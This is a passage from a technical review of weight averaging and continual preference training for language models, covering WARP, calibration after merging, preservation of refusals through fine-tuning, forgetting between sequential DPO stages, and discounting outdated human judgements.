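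Each round improved the trade-off between reward and KL, but by less than the round before. The reward model is reliable only for answers close to those of the original model, so Ramé and colleagues also compared answers side by side with those of two other open models. They gave an answer 0.5 points if it was slightly better, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better, and subtracted the same amounts if it was worse.

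| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, an official release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, 3 rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving anchor alone only matched the official release, so the lead came from merging and repetition. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps across all the runs, about five times as many as a single 9,000-step run.

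The evidence that WARP protects old abilities is indirect. Ramé and colleagues measure forgetting by KL divergence from the original model, but other experiments give conflicting results on how well KL predicts forgetting. They also report that WARP beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on six standard tests, including grade-school mathematics (66.8% against 55.6%) and MMLU (57.6% against 56.4%). But Gemma 7B 1.1 was trained differently. A comparison with WARP's own starting model would have shown which abilities the procedure preserved.

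### What a moving anchor can and cannot hold back

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) keeps the moving anchor but changes how training uses the KL penalty. WARP subtracts one penalty for the whole answer from the reward, so each token is also penalised for divergence in the tokens after it, and this misplaced penalty is large in a long chain of reasoning. Zhang and Ba penalise each position separately. They also measure the penalty more precisely. Common methods estimate it from the one sampled token, while theirs calculates it exactly for the about 32 most probable tokens and uses a single random sample to cover the rest.

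They trained a 3B Qwen model to use a search engine to answer questions and averaged its scores over seven tests. GRPO with an ordinary frozen anchor scored 31.2%, and a moving anchor raised this to 34.8%. The more precise penalty raised it further to about 42%, so roughly a third of the improvement came from averaging. Their WARP baseline, which used a whole-answer penalty, scored 10.6%. In a separate mathematics experiment, a 1.5B model's average score rose from 50.3% to 52.8%.

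The anchor takes no extra memory, because training with a KL penalty already requires a second set of weights. It also didn't seem to narrow the range of solutions the mathematics model could find, since the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose along with the accuracy of single attempts.

These are all scores on the new task, with rewards for correct answers and no human preferences involved. They don't show whether the model kept its other abilities, but the paper's analysis of the anchor gives some idea of what to expect. Let s be the curvature of the KL divergence in some direction, which measures how strongly a move in that direction changes the model's answers. If the reward keeps pushing the weights steadily that way, the equations imply that they settle at a fraction

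α/(α + ηβs)

of the speed they would have without a penalty, where η is the learning rate. With α = 0.01 and ηβs = 0.09, they move at a tenth of that speed. A frozen anchor corresponds to α = 0, and the weights eventually stop. A moving anchor slows the most disruptive changes but never stops them, so in a long run it cannot replace averaging with the original weights.

### More accurate, less overconfident, less safe

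Averaging can also restore something that accuracy tests miss. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The usual measure sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* found that pretrained Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models are well calibrated and their instruction-tuned versions are badly overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence in the Gemma models jumped from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

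The table shows how averaging the two versions of Gemma 3 12B affected its scores on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval, difficult competition mathematics, and ToxiGen (the test of toxic output, where higher scores mean safer output). These merges follow an arc, but straight-line averages scored within about a point of them on the first four measures.

| α | MMLU-Pro (%) | Calibration error | IFEval (%) | Mathematics (%) | ToxiGen (%) |
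|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model scores higher on knowledge tests than either of the models it came from, and its calibration error is half that of the instruction-tuned model. The 27B model shows the same pattern, gaining about four points on MMLU-Pro over its instruction-tuned version. But the 12B model loses 30 points on instruction following, which the later training was in large part meant to improve.

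α = 0.9 looks like a bargain until the last column. Putting back just a tenth of the pretrained weights cost less than a point on IFEval and 28 points on ToxiGen, or about two thirds of what the later training had gained there. The quadratic argument would predict a loss of 1%. Safe behaviour may be unusually fragile, or the test may be crude. The score barely changes between α = 0 and α = 0.5, which could happen if the model was giving the same answer to nearly every question.

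In other models, the improvement came with lower scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B at α = 0.9 slightly beat its instruction-tuned version on a set of hard reasoning tasks and cut the calibration error on them from 0.198 to 0.074, but its IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%. Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score fell from 71.4% to 56.8% at the same α.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that every Qwen merge scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen than the pretrained model, and that most scored higher on a test of hazardous knowledge. These results slightly contradict the paper's argument that a merged model is always at least as safe as the pretrained one, which anyone can already download.

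Overconfidence also makes a model's answers less varied, and averaging seems to help with this. On SimBench, which asks a model to predict how a group of people's answers will be distributed, the best averaged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 7.7 for the pretrained one. These results can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the released models had been through several kinds of training after pretraining.

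### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Later fine-tuning can undo some of the effects of preference training, and it often weakens a model's refusals even when the data is ordinary. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) tested averaging as a remedy on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and using software tools, with three runs for each combination of model and task. They then gave the models harmful requests and used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful.

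They used LoRA, so the average is simply W₀ + αBA, which keeps the original model and turns down the addition.

Fine-tuning made all the models answer more harmful requests. Averaging often brought the rate back close to the original, while performance on the new task held steady or improved. The researchers chose α only by performance on the new task, so the safety results did not influence the choice. For Llama 3, averaging also restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions. The loss of safety did not consistently depend on model size, since the smaller Qwen models lost more than the larger ones, but the larger Gemma model lost more than the smaller one. Averaging helped at every size they tried, from 1.5B to 9B.

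However, the project compared averaging only with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, and neither helped much. A lower learning rate might have done better. The project also tested only direct harmful requests. Models that refuse those may still comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

### Averaging the reference in repeated DPO

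Some developers run DPO in rounds. The current model writes new answers, a judge picks the better one of each pair, and the model trains on those choices. DPO's loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is lower when the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than a reference model does. In repeated DPO, the reference is usually the model from the previous round. If some of the judgements were wrong, that model has already learned the mistakes, and the next round builds on them.

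*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) replaces this reference with a weighted average of the models from all the rounds so far. A short optimisation sets each model's share so that the average ranks the right answer higher in as many pairs as possible. An extra term favours more even shares, because otherwise nearly all the weight tends to go to one model.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, with three rounds of training and 10% of the preference judgements deliberately reversed. Ordinary repeated DPO peaked in the second round and got worse in the third. With the averaged reference, GPT-4.1-nano preferred the final model's answers to the pre-DPO model's 68.4% of the time, and 58.7% on prompts from a different source. The 68.4% figure fell to 64.8% when the extra term was strong enough to make the shares almost equal, and was 63.0% without the term.

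The averaging here protects the preference training itself from bad labels. These win rates don't measure whether the model can still translate or do arithmetic. The method also doesn't average the released weights, since the final model is the one the last round produces.

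## Does training on new preferences erase earlier ones?

A developer may train a model to be helpful, then later train it to avoid harmful answers, and will normally want to keep both preferences. The second round of training can weaken the first preference, in addition to any alignment tax on general abilities. Whether the first preference weakens depends largely on which two preferences are involved.

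### Two preferences in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one preference and then on another. They tried both orders on four datasets:

- HH-RLHF has separate sets of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two sets share fewer than 1% of their prompts and never contradict each other on the same pair of answers.
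- HelpSteer2 rates answers for verbosity (how much detail they give) and coherence, among other qualities.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer, which makes that preference easy to learn.
- UltraFeedback covers instruction following and honesty, two qualities that often go together.

They trained only LoRA's added weights. The second stage started from the first stage's result and also used it as DPO's reference model, but testing always used the original Llama as the reference. They measured a margin, the quantity inside σ in DPO's loss. It equals β times the increase, relative to the original model, in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one.

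The margin is zero for the original model and positive if training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. With the β of 0.3 used here, a margin of 0.73 means the odds have grown about elevenfold. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs with a positive margin, and the original model scores 50% by definition. The table shows how the second stage affected the first preference.

| Dataset | Trained first, then second | Margin of first preference: before / after | Accuracy: before / after (%) |
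|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 0.73 / 0.23 | 66.1 / 55.4 |
| | Harmless, helpful | 0.93 / 0.71 | 67.0 / 61.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.05 / 3.78 | 86.1 / 80.1 |
| | Coherence, verbosity | 0.93 / 0.72 | 66.0 / 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 14.07 / 16.93 | 95.6 / 95.9 |
| | Helpful, harmless | 0.62 / 1.23 | 67.3 / 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, honesty | 8.20 / 15.11 | 85.1 / 87.8 |
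| | Honesty, instructions | 5.33 / 13.11 | 82.4 / 84.1 |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed 24% of the harmlessness margin. Training on harmlessness first also gave slightly better final results on both preferences. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin learned first rose during later training, and on UltraFeedback, training on either preference increased the margin on the other.

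In the other PKU-SafeRLHF run, the helpfulness margin doubled but accuracy fell by ten points. The margin is a mean, so large gains on some pairs can outweigh small losses on many others. Accuracy on the first preference fell in five of the eight runs, but it always stayed above the original model's level.

The datasets differ in training length as well as in how well their preferences fit together. Each UltraFeedback stage took 875 training steps, against about 281 for HH-RLHF and fewer than 70 for HelpSteer2. Bhandari and colleagues used one model and one random seed, and they scored prewritten answers instead of having the model write its own. An accuracy of 61% on harmlessness therefore doesn't measure how often the model would write something harmful.

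### A trade-off more than erasure

Because the study covers both orders, it also shows how each kind of training affects a model that has not yet learned the other preference. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 in a model already trained to be helpful, and by 0.508 in the original model, which had no helpfulness training to forget.

In all eight comparisons, training on the new preference had an effect in the same direction in the second stage as it did on the original model. On UltraFeedback, honesty training raised the instruction-following margin by 6.9 in the second stage and by 6.2 in the original model. The sizes sometimes differed widely. Verbosity training lowered coherence by 0.205 after coherence training, but by only 0.005 without it. Still, on HH-RLHF, much of the apparent forgetting seems to be an effect that training on the new preference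 has even without the earlier training. A developer could estimate that effect in advance by training a copy of the original model on the new preference alone.

Averages also hide changes in both directions, so Bhandari and colleagues tracked each pair of answers separately. They measured the model's average log-probability per token on the preferred answer minus that on the rejected one, without a reference model. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, this difference grew for 39% of the helpfulness pairs. Even on UltraFeedback, it did not grow for about a fifth of the pairs.

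They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the model preferred the better answer after the first stage. In the HH-RLHF run that began with helpfulness, the top quarter lost 0.093 on average and the bottom quarter lost nothing. On UltraFeedback, the top quarter gained the most: 0.81 in one training order and 1.03 in the other. Both patterns could appear if the second stage roughly scaled all existing preferences down or up, so they need not mean that it specifically affects the pairs with the strongest preferences.

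### Are the two preferences pulling against each other?

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that when a model loses an earlier preference, the main cause is probably not that the two objectives push the weights in opposite directions. They paused the second stage of training at intervals and compared its gradient with the gradient of the first objective. The mean cosine similarity was between −0.007 and 0.028 in every run, so the gradients were almost at right angles. Other possible causes are indirect drift, an imbalance in how strongly the two datasets push the weights, and the lack of further training on the old preference.

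This is weaker evidence than it seems. On UltraFeedback, the cosines were just 0.004 and −0.001, even though training on either preference greatly strengthened the other. A test that misses an effect this strong could also miss conflict. The cosines are probably near zero partly because gradients from small batches are noisy. Comparing two batches from the same objective would show how high the cosine can get with this much noise.

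They also found that the second stage changed the LoRA weights in a direction at right angles to the first-stage weights, treated as a single vector. But LoRA normally starts one of its two matrices at random values, and with the usual settings, untrained weights of this shape have a length of about 48.9. The first-stage weights had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4, so nearly all of their length came from the random starting values. Almost any update would be at right angles to such weights.

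### Methods that try to keep earlier preferences

Several methods are designed to add a new preference without losing the old one. They differ in whether they retain the model's own good answers, stored human judgements, or earlier changes to the weights.

CPPO, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, built on the reinforcement learning method PPO, needs no old examples. The model writes answers and a reward model scores them. Each answer y then gets a learning weight a and a retention weight b, and training maximises roughly

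a(y) × (PPO's usual objective) − b(y)[log π(y) − log π_old(y)]²

The second term penalises changing the probability of an answer. If an answer is unusually likely and scores unusually well, both weights go up, because the old model already favours a good answer. If it is likely but scores badly, or unlikely but scores well, a goes up and b goes down, which lets the model change how often it gives that answer. CPPO treats answers that are both unlikely and low-scoring as noise and lowers both weights.

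Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, keep a sample of old judgements, with a fixed target for each. In theory, the best model for a reward r, under a KL penalty of strength β that holds it near the previous model, gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Summing this over all possible answers is infeasible, so COPR uses only the answers that people ranked for a given prompt. It also keeps the rewards within fixed bounds. Suppose the old model gives the better answer 40% of the probability and the worse answer 60%, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and β is 1. The target is then about 64% for the better answer and 36% for the worse. DPO's loss has no such target and keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens.

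In later updates, COPR penalises the model for moving away from the stored targets. The penalty gets stronger whenever the model is further from them than it was at the start of the update.

LifeAlign, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combines replay with two further steps. It first multiplies DPO's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability, according to DPO's formula, that the model ranks the pair correctly. At p = 0.9 the factor is 0.01, so training nearly ignores pairs the model has already learned. (The paper describes the loss as almost identical to DPO's for pairs not yet learned, but at p = 0.5 the factor is already down to a quarter.)

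LifeAlign then filters the LoRA update before adding it to the model:

1. Keep only the strongest directions of the update, enough to account for 90% of its squared size.
2. Split the result into a part Δ_∥ that lies along earlier updates and a part Δ_⊥ at right angles to them.
3. Halve the first part and add both to the old weights, which gives θ_old + Δ_⊥ + 0.5Δ_∥.

LifeAlign calls this consolidating short-term memory into long-term memory. It is also a selective form of endpoint averaging, because it halves only Δ_∥, while an ordinary average at α = 0.5 would halve both parts. If updates for different preferences are nearly at right angles, as fine-tuning updates often are, Δ_∥ is small and halving it can't change much.

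### How well they work

CPPO did very well on the test its developers designed. A small GPT-2 model learned to summarise Reddit posts, first from judgements about posts on relationships and then from judgements about posts on 28 other topics. During the second stage, its score on relationship posts fell by 0.08 with ordinary PPO and by 0.04 with PPO plus EWC, but rose by 0.16 with CPPO. CPPO's final score was 3.2, compared with 2.6 for PPO and 2.7 for retraining on all the data.

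People presumably want similar things from summaries on any topic, so the second stage may just have given the model more practice. The scoring model also rated CPPO's summaries above human-written ones, but human judges preferred the human-written summaries to those from a larger model trained with CPPO.

COPR's main test changes the task itself at each stage of training. A 7B Llama model learned to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise Reddit posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Automatic preference models scored its output on each task from 0 to 1.

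| Method | Final average | Mean change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| CPPO | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR with 5% of old data | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| RLHF retrained on all data | 0.786 | – |

COPR came close to full retraining, but much of its protection comes from having old examples. Without its constraint on old judgements, the mean loss on earlier tasks was 0.056. Ordinary replay of the stored examples cut this to 0.025, and the constraint brought it down to 0.019.

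The preprint, *COPR* (2024), used a slightly different loss function and varied the amount of old data replayed. With 1%, the final average was 0.764 and the drop in score on earlier tasks was 0.041. With 10%, they were 0.784 and 0.019. The average held up at 1%, which supports the preprint's conclusion that COPR can work with very little replay, but the model forgot about as much as one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting.

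When only the topic changed, CPPO again did best, averaging 0.890 on questions from 18 online forums in three groups, compared with 0.877 for COPR and 0.879 for retraining. Zhang and colleagues think CPPO's weakness when tasks change comes from its reward model, which also has to learn each task in turn.

Li and colleagues used a longer sequence of six datasets, covering general requests, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Another language model scored the answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B as percentages.

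| Method | Final average | Mean change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all six together | 57.0 | – |

Most of the improvement came from the filtering step. Adding it to plain replay reduced the drop in scores on earlier tasks from 7.0 points to almost nothing, while the new loss function alone reduced it only to 4.5. LifeAlign's advantage over replay was smaller with other models. It was 3.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.7 on Mistral 7B, where LifeAlign also lost 1.7 points on earlier tasks. Each task began with three passes of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and the *CapTrack* results suggest that this fine-tuning caused some of the forgetting.

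### The comparison nobody has made

None of these papers compares its method with weight averaging, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to make that comparison by training a model on one preference, then a different one, and testing it on both. The closest experiments don't test whether averaging preserves an earlier preference. Fu and Xue average models from successive rounds of DPO, but every round teaches the same preferences. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) averages checkpoints from a single run of preference training, and the averaged model improved on the final checkpoint by about 1% on a combined score for truthfulness and low toxicity. Lecorvé and colleagues also averaged weights after DPO, but they had no earlier preference to preserve.

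The figures from Bhandari and colleagues allow a rough prediction. What follows is inference, since they averaged no weights. The simplest assumption is that a preference's margin changes in proportion along the line between the two checkpoints:

margin at α ≈ (1 − α) × margin after stage one + α × margin after stage two

The quadratic argument that an equal average keeps only a quarter of the forgetting fits poorly here. It assumes that the old weights minimize the old loss, but a DPO margin can always grow further. The simpler assumption also has some support from HH-RLHF, where the effects of the two stages roughly add up.

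| Order | Preference | After stage one | After stage two | Predicted equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | Helpful | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| | Harmless | −0.36 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | Harmless | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| | Helpful | −0.51 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | Instructions | 8.20 | 15.11 | 11.65 |
| | Honesty | 7.47 | 13.57 | 10.52 |
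| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | Helpful | 0.62 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| | Harmless | 1.32 | 13.18 | 7.25 |

On HH-RLHF, averaging could restore half of the lost margin, but it would lose about 1.9 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness recovered. With the training order reversed, it would lose 3.6 points of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness recovered, and the equal average would be less helpful than the original model. The first stage had pushed the preference it wasn't training below its starting level, and averaging halfway back to that stage's model brings back part of that loss.

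This may be too pessimistic. If the quadratic rule held for both preferences, the first average would keep margins of about 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.37 for harmlessness, which many developers would accept. On UltraFeedback there is no lost margin to restore, so averaging would only reduce the gains on both preferences.

Averaging looks most promising for the PKU-SafeRLHF model that learned helpfulness first. Harmlessness training cut its helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4%, but also produced a harmlessness margin far larger than necessary to rank most pairs correctly. An equal average would still have a margin of about 7, so it might recover some of the lost helpfulness accuracy while losing little harmlessness accuracy. Testing this would require only the two saved checkpoints and no new training. With LoRA, the average should combine the full weight changes BA, because averaging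 B and A separately gives a slightly different model.

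## If people's preferences have changed, should the old weights still count?

Preference drift is change over time in what people want from a model, so that old judgements no longer hold. After such a change, a model that still acts on the old preference is out of date, and restoring that preference by averaging weights makes the model worse. The usual measures of forgetting still count its loss as damage, because they count any lost preference that way.

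### Four kinds of change

Suppose a developer trained a model on last year's judgements and has now collected this year's. What the developer should do depends on how the two sets are related.

| Change | Example | Is forgetting the old preference a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | First how to summarise news, then how to explain code | Yes |
| Refinement | First no medical advice, then doses printed on the packet but still no diagnoses | Only outside the exception |
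| Reversal | First long answers, then short ones | No |
| Disagreement between groups | First American judges, then German ones | Yes, unless the developer means to serve only the second group |

When groups disagree, the dates are an accident. Training on one group after the other favours whichever group happened to judge last.

Some apparent changes of mind are only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and six scenarios came up twice in every session. Depending on the scenario, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others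 just fluctuated. Models trained to predict people's answers had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

If old and new judgements cover the same pairs of answers, a developer can measure how often they disagree. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) uses this conflict rate to compare two qualities of an answer. In one human-rated dataset, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in 2.7% of pairs, while helpfulness and brevity did so in 77.4%. The same rate could compare judgements from two dates. A rate near 100% would suggest that preferences had reversed, but a rate of 20% might be only noise, because someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will contradict themselves on 32% of repeated questions. Disagreement could also arise because different people made the new judgements, even if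 nobody changed their mind.

### A skill and a preference in two weights

Suppose a model has two weights. The first carries a skill, such as arithmetic, and works best at 1. The second carries a preference about length, where 0 gives long answers and 1 gives short ones. The old model is at (1, 0), which was right when people wanted long answers. People now want short answers, so the right setting is (1, 1). The new training moves the second weight to 1 but also damages the skill by moving the first to 0, so the new model ends up at (0, 1).

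An average of the two models has weights (1 − α, α). The midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), restores half of the skill and undoes half of the preference change. A smaller α restores more of the skill but also undoes more of the preference change, and a larger α does the opposite. Training changed the weights by −1 and +1, and averaging multiplies both changes by α. The two checkpoints alone don't show that the first change is damage and the second an improvement.

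The midpoint may still be the best compromise. Its total squared distance from the right setting is 0.5, compared with 1 for either checkpoint. A developer who chooses α by testing should first remove or relabel any test questions that reward the old preference, since each one inflates the old model's score.

### Separating damage from change

Giving each weight its own mixing share solves the example easily, since setting α to 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second gives (1, 1). Lin and colleagues average layer by layer, which is a coarse version of this and helps here only if the skill and the preference depend on different layers. Their method sets the shares using answers that a reward model scores highly, so the reward model would have to reflect current preferences.

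Fisher-weighted averaging can favour the old value of one weight and the new value of another, provided the developer chooses the old data carefully. Suppose the old arithmetic data give the first weight an importance of 1 and the second 0, while the new judgements give them 0.1 and 1. The equal-share Fisher average is then about (0.91, 1), which is nearly right. If the old data also include last year's judgements about length, the second weight's old importance might rise to 1, and its average would fall back to 0.5. The developer should estimate importance from data on the skills worth keeping and leave out data on preferences people have abandoned.

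Another option is to average first and then train again on current preferences. In the two-weight example, this achieves nothing if the second round harms the skill at the same rate as the first. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the preference gains 0.5, the skill loses 0.5, and the model is back at (0, 1). The second round has to harm the skill at a lower rate or include some arithmetic. Real networks may lose less of the skill, since SFA, which also continues training after averaging, sometimes kept more of an old skill than endpoint averaging did at the same distance from the old weights.

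Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, provide some evidence on training after a merge. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5 7B, each on a different value (following instructions, honesty, helpfulness or truthfulness), and merged them with a rule that weights each parameter separately. The merged model averaged 35.7 on five preference benchmarks, compared with 41.2 for the original model. A further round of DPO raised this to 46.4, and adding a penalty for moving away from the four specialised models raised it to 49.0.

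A plain equal average of the same four models scored 46.4 with no further training, so the extra DPO may mostly have repaired damage done by the elaborate merge. That makes the result weaker evidence for training after averaging than it first appears. The experiment also doesn't show whether a second round of training removes an old preference that averaging has brought back, because none of the four values was out of date.

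### Giving old judgements less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with drift in the training data instead of the weights. They assume that the reward people attach to an answer depends on time. If r(y, t) is the reward for answer y at time t, the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(y₁, t) − r(y₂, t))

Ordinary DPO leaves out t, so when people change their minds it treats the contradictory judgements as noise and learns equally from all of them. The method proposed by Son and colleagues, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies each judgement's loss by a discount:

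L = Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) ℓ_i

Here ℓ_i is DPO's usual loss for judgement i, t_i is when someone made that judgement, T is the current time step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Judgements from the latest step have a weight of 1, and each further step of age multiplies the weight by γ. At γ = 0.95, a judgement ten steps older has a weight of 0.60, and one fifty steps older has a weight of 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

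Discounting older judgements reduces the effective amount of data. With γ = 0.95 and 100 steps of data, the weights add up to only about 20 steps' worth of fresh judgements. A smaller γ reduces the influence of outdated judgements further but makes the result noisier.

Son and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this trade-off. It limits the regret, which is how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for today's preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

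d√B / n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of judgements, d is the number of weights, and B limits the total distance that the ideal weights moved while people were giving their judgements. More drift loosens the bound, and more data tightens it, though slowly. If B stays fixed, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many judgements. Standard bounds for unchanging preferences shrink like 1/√n, so halving them takes only four times as many.

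The proof covers models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that judgements arrive at a roughly steady rate and that the developer knows B, which determines the recommended γ. The guarantee is useful when preferences change by a limited amount or more and more slowly. If they drift at a constant speed, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets larger as data accumulate.

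### Testing the discount on simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the idea on a small artificial problem with 100 time steps and 20 judgements per step. The true preference stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed. NS-DPO clearly beat DPO, and its final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. Discarding all judgements from before a cut-off date eventually did about as well as NS-DPO but needed more training.

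They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on three datasets with simulated drift. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs that the model ranked according to the latest preferences, so guessing would score about 50%.

In the first dataset, answers to survey questions about global issues shifted gradually from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO scored above 60% and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt did not help DPO much.

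In the second dataset, preferences changed suddenly. One reward model chose the better answer until step 51, 66 or 81, and another chose it afterwards. When the two models disagreed on at most 70% of the training pairs, DPO did as well as NS-DPO. When they disagreed on more and the change came late, DPO mostly learned the old preference, because most of the data still reflected it, while NS-DPO stayed above 50%.

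In the third, the preference changed from helpfulness to safety. NS-DPO led by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. (The printed formula for the gradual change runs backwards, presumably by mistake.) Across the experiments with sudden changes, it led by up to 20 points. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

For the third dataset, Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that includes the step at which preferences changed. A change at step 51 gives a γ of about 0.91, and one at step 81 gives about 0.76. Developers seldom know the time of a change this exactly, although the wide range of good values in the artificial problem suggests that a rough guess may be enough. Another limitation is that testing on prewritten pairs doesn't show what the model would write itself.

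The survey experiment also shows that a change in opinion over time and a disagreement between groups can look the same in the data. It treats American opinion as the past and German opinion as the present. If the developer had simply polled the Americans first, the same discount would give their opinions almost no weight.

### Old judgements or old weights?

In the two-weight example, discounting old judgements would bring the preference close to 1 but would not help arithmetic, so the model would still end up near (0, 1). Averaging restores some arithmetic but also brings back some of the old preference.

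Discounting old judgements requires the judgements and their dates, unless the developer drops them altogether and trains only on new ones. Weight averaging requires only the old checkpoint. In a moving average of checkpoints, old updates fade at the same rate as under a discount of γ = 1 − α only if every checkpoint was trained from the original model.

A judgement's age is a poor indicator of whether it still holds. People's views on summarising the news may not have changed, yet at γ = 0.95 a judgement from fifty steps ago has almost no influence. If no newer judgement contradicts it, even a small weight pushes the model in the right direction, but the model may need long training to learn it. Discounting only the judgements that newer ones contradict would work better when new judgements refine old ones or cover new subjects, but it would require a way to recognise when judgements about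 different prompts contradict each other.

Methods designed to keep earlier preferences can make it harder to reverse them. COPR holds the model to fixed targets for old judgements, right or wrong. LifeAlign halves the part of an update that lies along earlier updates, which may be almost all of an update that undoes an earlier one. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training has to reweight competing old preferences instead of treating all old knowledge as equally reusable.

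### Averaging models that want different things

When two groups disagree, or when a developer wants to keep part of an old preference, the aim is a model that balances both preferences. The developer can train a model on a mixture of the two, but averaging two separately trained models takes less compute, because changing the balance only requires changing the averaging coefficient α.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Rewarded soups*. They trained copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each on a different reward, and averaged their weights in various proportions. For comparison, they trained separate models on various mixtures of the rewards. The table compares the full range of trade-offs each approach reached. Each figure is the area between those trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better.

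| Task | Averaged models | Models trained on mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Captioning images | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The averages closely matched the mixtures, although they came from only two training runs. The language model was LLaMA 7B. One reward for news summaries favoured completeness and the other favoured factual accuracy, but a good summary can be both complete and accurate.

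Averages did better against mixtures when the rewards were similar, and Rame and colleagues accept that they would probably do worse when rewards are fully opposed. Part of the reason is that a single α has to serve every weight. Their theory assumes quadratic rewards and gives a limit on the resulting loss. For two rewards that matter equally, and where each model would lose the same amount Δ on the other's reward, the best average falls short of the best possible weights by at most

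(Δ/4) × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. If the curvatures are the same, M is 1 and averaging loses nothing. At M = 10, averaging can lose up to about 17% of Δ. The earlier example with the losses x² + 0.1y² and 0.1(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² reaches this limit exactly, so the limit can't be improved in general.

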